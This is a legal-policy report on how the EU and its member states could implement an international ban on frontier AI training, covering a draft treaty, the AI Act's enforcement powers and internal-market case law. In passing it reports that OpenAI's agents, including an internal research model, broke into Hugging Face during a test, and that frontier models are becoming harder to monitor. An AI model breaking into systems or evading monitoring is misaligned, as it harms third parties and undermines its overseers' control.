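# Who in the European Union could ban frontier AI training under an international treaty

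## What a treaty would demand and how the EU divides power

The European Union's 27 member states have given some of their law-making powers to common institutions and kept the rest. Whether the Union or a member state may ban an activity therefore depends on the activity and the purpose of the ban. The Union has wide powers over goods and services that cross its internal borders but hardly any over national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves to each member state. A ban on training the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models would concern both fields and several others.

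Developers build a model by training it, which means having computers adjust billions of the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its data. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier training means training a general-purpose model, one that can handle many different tasks, at or near the largest scale in use.

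No treaty bans frontier AI training. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not limit it, and in December 2026 European governments were still calling for talks on a global agreement of any kind. This report therefore uses a draft treaty as its example, taken from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superhuman AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The draft is meant to stop everyone from building such a system until someone knows how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

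### The example treaty

The draft sorts training runs by size. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must first report the run to the treaty's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training. Further training of models that predate the agreement has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. This is because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their developers had made many of them publicly downloadable.

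Inspectors cannot see a calculation from outside a building, so the draft also controls hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors can monitor. The limit of 16 is based on how long such a cluster would take to reach the draft's training thresholds. In the 8-bit format that suits AI training, an H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half their peak perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, reaching the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP takes a week and reaching the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes two years. An owner of undeclared chips could therefore reach the lower threshold but would be unlikely to reach the upper one. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring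 them under monitoring.

The draft leaves nearly all of domestic implementation open. Each Party promises not to train above the thresholds itself and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so, but it can choose which laws to use. Only the article on research goes further, requiring each Party to create or empower a domestic agency that can impose deterrent penalties, and to pass or amend the statutes those penalties need. The EU divides the many powers this would take between the Union and its member states, whereas in a unitary state it is fairly clear who would act.

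| Obligation in the draft of Scher and colleagues | Power that someone inside the EU would need |
|---|---|
| Prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and submit those above 10^22 for approval (Article IV) | Forbid companies, universities and public bodies to train, and halt a run in progress |
| Place larger chip clusters in declared facilities (Article V) | Make owners register hardware and sometimes move it |
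| Control sales of AI chips and of the machines that make them (Article VI) | License transfers, including transfers within the EU |
| Restrict research that makes AI training more efficient (Articles VIII and IX) | Forbid funding and publication, and punish offenders |
| Accept challenge inspections within 24 hours (Article X) | Open any suspected site to foreign officials |
| Protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum (Article X) | Void confidentiality clauses and admit people to the territory |

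The rule on sales would immediately affect ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Under the draft, every transfer of chip-making equipment, even between two Parties, needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. ASML could not deliver a machine to an American factory unless China agreed.

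The ban covers training by the Party itself, so a defence ministry faces the same 10^24 FLOP limit as a start-up. At facilities that matter to national security, the draft lets the technical body rely more on automated measurements and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres, but reply that someone must still verify that no dangerous training happens there. That position conflicts with the EU's habit of leaving defence and national security out of its legislation.

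The preamble opens with "The States concluding this Agreement", and the trade rules distinguish Parties from "non-Party States". Under that wording, France or Germany could sign but the Union could not, unless negotiators added a clause for regional organisations like those in many environmental treaties. The drafters did consider Taiwan, which they would bind through a side arrangement like the one that allows international nuclear inspections there although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did not write the text with the EU in mind. For example, it allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each Party's territory, which would mean 20 for the whole Union if it were the only European Party, but up to 540 if its 27 members were separate Parties.

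The thresholds can also change. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body may change them immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council must approve the change. An EU statute that specified 10^24 could therefore become outdated immediately, and EU legislation is slow. The AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, took three years from proposal to adoption. A statute can empower the European Commission, the Union's executive, to update a technical figure, as the AI Act does for its own threshold. Whoever enforces the ban in Europe would need a similar power from the first day, and would be using it to follow decisions made by the United States and China.

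### How the thresholds compare

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is ten times the treaty's ceiling, and crossing it brings extra duties, not a ban. California's 2025 frontier AI law starts at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked. Both were meant to make developers disclose information. Scher and colleagues estimate that training used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B. The example treaty would have prohibited both training runs, although both fall below the AI Act's threshold.

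It makes sense for a ban to start at a lower threshold than a disclosure rule. A regulator who sets a reporting threshold too high misses some information and can lower it next year, but a treaty ceiling set too high lets someone build what the treaty exists to prevent. The draft counts operations as a substitute for limiting capabilities directly, because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do.

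Any fixed limit on training computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. They propose a low ceiling and a ban on research into more efficient training. The research ban is much harder to reconcile with European law, which treats scientific freedom as a fundamental right, but without it the ceiling would not stay effective for long.

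The draft is also out of date on existing models. It lets them keep running because in August 2025 they did not seem capable enough to speed the arrival of superintelligence much, but it warns that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control use as well as training. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A treaty negotiated in 2027 might well limit the running of models too, and the table above would then need another row.

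The discussion so far concerns a ban on everyone. Other proposals would set up one joint global AI project and allow only that project to continue. The example treaty contains a faint trace of this idea. Its technical body may authorise larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology, and the proposal includes a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Both designs require a power to prohibit, but exempting a joint project also requires someone to join an international organisation, pay for it, perhaps host its data centre, and defend in court a rule that forbids Mistral, the French AI company, to do what the joint project may do. The EU might well have the power to impose the prohibition but lack the power to do some of the rest.

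### How the Union divides power

Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only where its member states have given it the power in the EU Treaties. All other powers stay with the member states. The Treaties contain no article on AI, so an EU-wide ban would have to be based on another article. That article, called the legal basis, also determines the voting rule and the European Parliament's role.

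In the EU Treaties, "competence" means the power to act in a field. Where the Union has exclusive competence, only it may legislate or conclude treaties, unless it empowers the member states to do so. Few fields are exclusive, and the relevant one here is trade policy, which bears on the sale of chips and lithography machines.

The EU and its member states share the power to legislate in most fields, including the internal market, where goods, services, people and capital move freely. In these fields, a member state may legislate only to the extent that the EU has not, a limit known as pre-emption. The AI Act already governs general-purpose models, so a government that wanted to ban training unilaterally would first have to show that the Act still allowed it to legislate.

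The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly to everyone in all member states without needing national legislation. A directive sets a result that each state must reach through its own law, which suits fields such as criminal penalties, where national systems differ.

When EU law and national law conflict, EU law prevails, and a national court must set the national rule aside. The Court of Justice established this principle, known as primacy, in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964. Primacy covers only EU acts that stay within the powers the member states have given the Union, and some national courts insist on checking this themselves. In 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court declared a European Central Bank bond-buying programme partly beyond the Union's competence. A training ban with a weak legal basis would risk a similar ruling.

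Four institutions would share the work. The Commission proposes nearly all legislation, oversees its application, and negotiates most treaties for the Union. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopts laws and authorises the Union to open treaty talks and to sign and conclude treaties. The European Council is a separate body of national leaders that sets political direction and passes no laws. The European Parliament legislates jointly with the Council in most fields and must consent to treaties in those fields, but it has little say over foreign and security policy. The Court of Justice can annul an act that rests on the wrong legal basis. It can also give an opinion on a treaty before the Union concludes it, and a negative opinion blocks the treaty unless its text or the EU Treaties are amended.

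The Council votes by one of two rules. A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. Unanimity, the normal rule in foreign and security policy, lets any one government stop a decision. The choice of rule could decide whether a training ban passes. France, which has about 15 per cent of the Union's population, could block a ban alone under unanimity, but under qualified majority it would need at least three allies with a large combined population.

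### The politics from September to December 2026

France is a realistic example. On 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used her annual State of the Union address to call for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Six days later, the Dutch government published a joint statement by the Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries, including Germany's chancellor and the prime ministers of Spain, the Netherlands and Canada. France did not sign, nor did the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan or India (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

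The statement calls for much less than the example treaty. It says companies should test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks, while governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also says United Nations members should consider creating an international body to write standards, monitor compliance, and convene governments once AI systems pass preset capability thresholds. Most of the legal difficulty in the EU arises because a training ban has to apply before a model exists, whereas mandatory pre-release testing applies to a finished model. Von der Leyen signed alongside the heads of several member states' governments, which is unproblematic in a political declaration but would raise hard questions in a binding treaty.

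National leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal European Council in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from the Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, The Brussels Times reported. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, stressed supervision and international cooperation, but the leaders spent much of the day on how to get more AI built in Europe. Von der Leyen spoke of seven "gigafactories" for AI computing and about €30 billion to pay for them, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Under the example treaty, all seven would be declared facilities with inspectors on site, and none could host a training run above 10^24 FLOP.

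*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with Congress but said they would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the leaders to support a Canadian idea for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The pact would involve common rules and oversight, which would fall far short of a ban on training.

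Hungary made the boldest proposal. At the telecommunications ministers' meeting in Brussels on 1 December, Zoltán Tanács, its minister for science and technology, said that the EU should initiate an international agreement on the safe development and use of AI, and that voluntary promises by companies were not enough. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), his government also wants a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could slow or stop work on a model during development or testing if they judged it too risky. This is closer to a power over training than anything in the September statement. Tanács argued that Europe would achieve far more by acting together than country by country, but that is a political argument and does not create any legal competence.

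His Greek colleague, Dimitris Papastergiou, asked for something more modest at the same meeting. He said governments could not let technology companies decide how much risk their societies should bear. According to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*, he proposed that the EU's publicly supported AI computing centres lend capacity to the AI Office so that it could test the companies' safeguards itself. The AI Office is the Commission department that enforces the AI Act on general-purpose models.

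## What the AI Act lets the EU stop today

Some of the powers that the Hungarian and Greek ministers asked for in December already exist. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, call for their withdrawal from the EU market and fine developers who refuse. It has no express power to halt a training run. The AI Act is product law, so its duties begin when a company brings a model or system to the EU market or puts a system to use there, which happens after training. Lawyers disagree about how far the duties cover training and whether they ever apply to a company that keeps its model to itself.

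### What triggers the Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists everyone the law covers, from importers and distributors to people affected by AI systems. Providers are the group that matters for training. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and then puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is something people can use that contains a model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. A system comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) lists only placing on the market. The European Commission describes the model rules in the same terms in its published answers about the Act.

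Whether the AI Act covers a model does not depend on where it is trained. The Act covers a model trained in Texas and sold in Paris, but on the face of Article 2(1) it does not cover one trained in Frankfurt and sold only in Texas. Article 2(1) also does not list data-centre owners who only rent out chips. Under the example treaty, by contrast, each Party is responsible for all training within its jurisdiction, whoever the customers are.

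Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. Training a model is development in the ordinary sense, so the Act seems not to cover frontier training until the model is released. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) divides development into early experiments, pre-training (the long run that produces a base model) and post-training (the later work that refines it). He considers it unclear whether the exclusion covers all three, though the wording gives little reason to limit it to some of them.

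The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the excluded activities must still comply with other EU law. The paragraph limits only this Act and gives nobody a right to train, so the Union could regulate training through another law or by amending the paragraph, if it has the competence. Legislators amended Article 2 in July 2026 but left paragraph 8 unchanged. Even the prohibition they added on systems that produce intimate images without consent leaves providers free to develop the technical capability, according to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

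Article 2(6) is a narrower exemption, but it continues to apply after a model or system is in use. It covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under Recital 25, by contrast, product-oriented research is exempt only until the product reaches the market or enters service. The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a test based on scale and purpose from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while trials to scale up production in a pilot plant count as product development. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberately planted flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research, but improving the pipeline that trains a company's next model would not.

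He acknowledges an obvious weakness in the analogy, which is that the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale. Under EU data-protection law, scientific research also includes applied and privately funded work. A consortium of universities that trained a very large model only for physics could plausibly rely on Article 2(6), but a company that also sells access to its model could not. Under the example treaty, both would need special authorisation above 10^24 FLOP. Article 2(3) separately excludes military and national-security uses from the Act.

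### Duties on the largest models

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models of any size. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

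Article 51 classifies a smaller group of models as carrying systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data set, the computation used, benchmark results and the model's reach in the internal market. A developer can predict the computation before training, because it has to reserve the chips in advance, but nobody can measure benchmark results or reach until the model exists.

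Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, so the two-week period can begin before training does. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The provider does not need the Commission's approval to train the model and may continue training while officials review the notification. The example treaty requires approval before training, even for runs a thousand times smaller than the Act's threshold.

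Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The systemic risks include those from developing the model as well as from selling and using it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, so Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) tells companies that the provider duties apply from then on.

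The Commission's guidelines apply the Act's risk-management duties from the start of pre-training. This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to development before market release. The duties probably cover training only if a release follows. A company that plans to sell its model in the EU has to assess risks during training because, at launch, it will have to show that it managed them from the start. If the model is never released, and nothing else counts as placing it on the market, the duties would never take effect. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could give Article 2(8) more weight than the Commission does.

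The closest thing to a rule that could stop training is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. As Pistillo points out, its signatories undertake to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they find its systemic risks acceptable. A signatory that finds them unacceptable during a training run has therefore promised to stop. However, the company itself decides what is acceptable, at least initially. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this promise, and Meta did not sign.

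### From questions to fines

The Commission's powers over model providers increase in steps. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each demand must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines. If the Commission is right about the life cycle, it could send such a demand to a company during an announced training run. It would learn what the company was doing and how it judged the risks, but the demand would not stop the run.

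Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the information a developer has provided is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including the source code. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* adds that independent experts may carry out the evaluation on the AI Office's behalf. An evaluation requires a model to test. Developers save working versions during training, so an evaluation before the end of a run is technically possible, but only if the Act covers the model.

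Article 93 is where a power to stop training would be, if there were one. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the Commission may request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives;
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
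- restriction of the model's availability on the market, or its withdrawal or recall.

The provision on reducing risk does not limit the kinds of measure, so the Commission could argue that it covers a pause in training. The argument would be fairly good for a model already on sale that its developer continues to train, because the Act plainly applies to that model and further training can make it more dangerous. The argument is much weaker for a new model, because the Commission would need to have completed an evaluation and to show that the developer already counted as a provider and that Article 2(8) does not exempt the training. It would also have to explain why Article 93 allows a pause in training when the most drastic measures it names all concern the market.

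A more secure route depends on the company's cooperation. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision. A company that volunteered to pause a run could therefore become legally bound to do so. Regulators have no power to ban the run, so they cannot use the threat of a ban to obtain such an offer, but they could threaten to keep the company's existing models off the market.

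The measures are called requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one, breaches its duties, withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Neither article lets the Commission seize chips or cut off a data centre's electricity.

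Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to interview people and inspect the provider's premises for some AI systems, including those whose developer also made the underlying model. The enforcement steps for general-purpose models include no such power. An official might therefore be able to inspect a company's premises to examine a chatbot, but have no equivalent power to inspect the training of its successor.

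### What the Commission has done since August

On 29 August, less than four weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety and security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A separate set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Office also asked these companies how they complied with EU copyright rules.

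In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The open letter to national leaders that month urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. None of the requests described so far was meant to interrupt training.

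The letter also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check their claims, including claims about computation. Such checks would matter even more under the example treaty. A developer that understates its computation today avoids some duties, at least until it is discovered, but under the treaty it would be hiding a prohibited run.

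The AI Office has limited staff for such checks. Soares reported in July that it employed 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, thought the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

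### Models that never leave the company

The July attack on Hugging Face added urgency to the old question of whether the AI Act covers models that a company never releases. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Starting from this disclosure, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover such models. Huijts, a lawyer writing on The Platform Law Blog that same month, considers internal research models and pre-release testing generally outside the Act's scope. He warns that the rules may not cover incidents in a controlled test environment at all.

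Internal deployment, meaning use of a model only inside the company that built it, is routine. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. Some models are never released, and companies increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones. Pistillo finds two ways in which the Act's definitions could cover a general-purpose model in internal use.

One option is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The definition covers supply for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The EU's deforestation regulation uses nearly the same phrase and includes use in the trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines also give use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But as Pistillo himself acknowledges, this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and nearly erases the Act's distinction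 between placing on the market and putting into service.

He finds the other route more persuasive. A company seldom uses a bare model. Its engineers connect the model to files, tools and computing power to make it useful, and the result is an AI system. Giving that system to the company's own staff in the EU puts it into service. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into such a system should also count as having placed the model on the market. Otherwise, the Act would apply to a modest internal system built on a specialised model but not to a more powerful one built on a general-purpose model, which makes little sense in a law about risk.

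Opponents can also find support in the text. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Automated AI research, the internal use that worries people most, seems to fit this exclusion. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Both sides can therefore quote recital 97, though a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it.

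Whether the Act covers the model probably depends on what the company does with it. If engineers in Paris use it every day to write code for a product the company sells, that use is commercial and the argument for coverage is strong. If a research team uses it only for experiments, Huijts's conclusion fits the wording of Article 3(63) better. The Court of Justice has not settled the point.

Even if the Act covers internal use, most of the training would still fall outside it. Pistillo himself says that Article 2(8) excludes the research and development that precede internal deployment. But development and internal deployment can overlap. Anthropic has disclosed that it gave staff several intermediate versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training. If staff in the EU use such a version through a coding agent, the system is arguably in service while the model is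 still in training. Duties would then apply before the training run ends, and the AI Office might be able to inspect the premises, since the same company made the agent and the model.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP with no release

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100 chips in a data centre near Frankfurt to train a general-purpose model with 10^26 FLOP. The company has no other AI products and intends never to release this one. At the speed assumed earlier, about 10^15 operations per second per chip, the run takes 58 days.

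| Time since the start | Computation so far | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 10^22 FLOP | Approval required under the example treaty |
| 83 minutes | 10^23 FLOP | Commission's sign of a general-purpose model |
| 14 hours | 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling of the example treaty |
| 6 days | 10^25 FLOP | AI Act's presumption of systemic risk |
| 58 days | 10^26 FLOP | End of the run |

The treaty would forbid the company to start the run, because it plans to pass the ceiling, but the AI Act does not. The company knows from its chip reservation that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, but it has no plan to place the model on the EU market, so on the usual reading of the Act it is not a provider and need not notify anyone. The data-centre owner has no duty under the Act to report the run either, so the Commission might first hear of it from a journalist or an employee.

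If the Commission did hear of the training on the tenth day, it could write to the company and ask whether anyone was using the model. If the company answered no, it could also argue that Article 91 did not apply to it. The Commission could dispute this only by showing that the company planned a release or was already using the model in the EU. It could not order the company to switch off the chips during the dispute.

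The position would change if 50 engineers in the company's Frankfurt office began using an intermediate version of the model as a coding agent in the sixth week. On the reading that Pistillo prefers, the company would then have put a system into service and placed a model with systemic risk on the market. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties in Article 55, but the run would be nearly over by that deadline. The Commission would still need an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it could request any measure to reduce the risk, and the company would reply that a pause in training is not such a measure. The further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents came in November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is twice the length of this entire run.

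A fine would probably not deter the company. With little or no turnover, it could be fined at most €15 million. The run uses about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $70 million at $2.50 an hour. An established company with large European sales has much more to lose in fines and market access.

If all the engineers work in California and only the chips are in Frankfurt, it is unclear whether they are using the system "in the Union", because the Act does not define the phrase for this purpose. If the company finishes the training run and only stores the model, nobody has put a system into service or placed anything on the market, so the Commission has nothing to withdraw.

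## Whether the internal-market power can support a training ban

The company near Frankfurt could complete its run of 10^26 FLOP because nothing in the AI Act forbids it. The Union would need a legal basis to prohibit such a run, and lawyers would look first at Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the power to legislate for the internal market. The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), already rests on that article, together with Article 16 on personal data. But Article 114 does not necessarily support a ban on training models just because it supports rules on selling them.

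### What Article 114 permits

Article 114 lets the European Parliament and the Council approximate national laws through measures that "have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". Approximation, more often called harmonisation, means replacing differing national rules with common ones. The Council decides by qualified majority. Paragraph 2 excludes tax, the free movement of persons and employees' rights, none of which matters much here. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers. Treaties have renumbered the article over time, so it appears in older judgments as Article 100a or Article 95.

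An argument for basing a training ban on Article 114 needs five premises:

1. National rules on frontier training differ, or will probably differ soon.
2. The differences obstruct trade between member states or appreciably distort competition.
3. An EU ban would actually remove those obstacles or distortions.
4. If it does, the legislature may let safety decide how strict the ban is.
5. A complete prohibition can count as harmonisation.

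The Court of Justice has largely accepted that the internal-market power can be used to protect safety and to impose complete prohibitions. A challenger would therefore focus on whether national rules differ, whether the differences affect the internal market, and whether a ban would help that market function.

### The tobacco advertising case

In 1998 the Parliament and the Council adopted a directive banning almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship in the European Community, the Union's predecessor. It still allowed advertising to consumers only at the point of sale, which accounted for 2 per cent of the industry's advertising budget. Germany asked the Court to annul the directive, arguing that it was really a health measure, in a field where the Treaty expressly excluded harmonisation, and that it hardly helped trade because most tobacco advertising stays within one country. In *Judgment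 of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court annulled the whole directive.

The Court held that the article gives the Union no general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve how that market works. A finding that national laws differ and that this creates an abstract risk of obstacles is not enough, because judges would then have almost nothing to review. The legislature may act against future obstacles only if they are likely. Distortions of competition must be appreciable, since national laws differ on nearly everything and most differences affect somebody's costs. Without that condition, the Court said, the Community's powers would be practically unlimited.

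Much of the advertising ban failed these tests. Banning tobacco advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did not help trade in those articles. The directive also let member states keep stricter rules and did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it. Advertising agencies in countries with looser rules earned more, but the Court considered the effect on competition remote and indirect.

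Even so, the judgment left the legislature a good deal of room to act. Germany had shown that newspapers and magazines with tobacco advertisements could still enter countries that banned such advertising, and that fewer than 5 per cent of magazines crossed a border. The Court still thought future obstacles to trade were probable, because national laws were becoming stricter, and said that the Community could ban tobacco advertising in the press and some forms of sponsorship. The Parliament and the Council adopted a narrower directive in 2003, and the Court upheld it in 2006 against a second German challenge.

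*Scope of EC harmonising powers revisited* records frequent criticism that the Court's case law gave the Community unlimited power over matters that belonged to the member states. The Court has mostly ruled in the Union's favour since 2000, which is encouraging for supporters of a training ban, but none of those cases concerned an activity as far removed from the market as a training run.

### Whether national rules would differ and matter

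The claim that national rules differ is weak on present evidence. France and Hungary have taken different positions on frontier AI, but these are policies, and the Court looks for differences between laws. The AI Act weakens the claim further because, according to its first recital, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly authorises them to. If so, national rules on training cannot diverge, and there is nothing to harmonise. The Union could answer that Article 2(8) leaves training before release outside the Act, so national legislatures may still be free to regulate it.

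An international treaty would make divergence between national laws much more likely. The example treaty lets each Party choose its own implementing laws, and 27 parliaments would be unlikely to choose the same penalties, method of counting FLOP and agency. The differences would be larger still if some governments refused to sign. The AI Act already justifies its use of Article 114 by the danger that diverging national rules could fragment the market and reduce legal certainty.

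Two judgments of May 2016 support reasoning from a treaty. Both concerned the 2014 Tobacco Products Directive, which banned flavoured cigarettes. Cigarette makers challenged the directive in *Philip Morris* (C-547/14), and Poland brought a separate action against the ban on menthol. Poland objected that national laws did not differ on menthol. The Court replied that they were likely to diverge, partly because guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention urged governments to restrict flavourings but left them wide discretion over how. It upheld the directive in both cases. An AI treaty that requires a ban and leaves the details to each state would give the EU legislature a similar argument, and probably a stronger one, because the tobacco guidelines were not binding.

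Suppose Germany bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and Poland does not. A German developer can rent chips in Poland and move its run there. The Court treated such relocation as a serious distortion in the advertising case, where differing sponsorship rules led organisers to move sports events between countries. If Germany forbids its companies to buy runs above the ceiling abroad, it restricts cross-border services. If it also refuses models trained above the ceiling in Poland, it blocks trade in the finished product.

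The Polish developer would also have a better model at lower cost. In the advertising case, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted differences in production costs as a reason to harmonise, and contrasted them with the remote advantage of advertising agencies. Its example was a directive on waste from factories that make titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In *Titanium Dioxide* (1991), the Court had held that the internal-market article was the correct basis for that directive because differing pollution rules give factories different costs. The case matters for training because the directive regulated what happened at the factory, not the pigment made there.

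The low ceiling helps to show that the distortion is appreciable. At the speed and price assumed for the Frankfurt run, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours and costs about $700,000. Many medium-sized software companies could afford that, so differences between national ceilings would affect far more than a few large laboratories.

### Whether a ban would remove the differences

The Union would have to draft the ban so that companies competed on equal terms. A free-movement clause should stop member states from excluding a model because of its training computation if the developer respected the EU ceiling, and a second clause should stop them from setting a different ceiling. The advertising directive had no free-movement clause and allowed stricter national rules. The 2014 tobacco directive has such a clause and lets governments go further only on specified matters, an arrangement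 the Court accepted in *Philip Morris*.

A harder objection is that a ban is supposed to remove an obstacle to trade but would instead spread it across the Union. The Court made a similar point in the advertising case. Tobacco companies in strict countries could compete only on price, and a Union-wide ban would have extended that restriction to everyone. By the same reasoning, an EU training ban would extend the German prohibition to Poland, and nobody could trade in newly trained large models.

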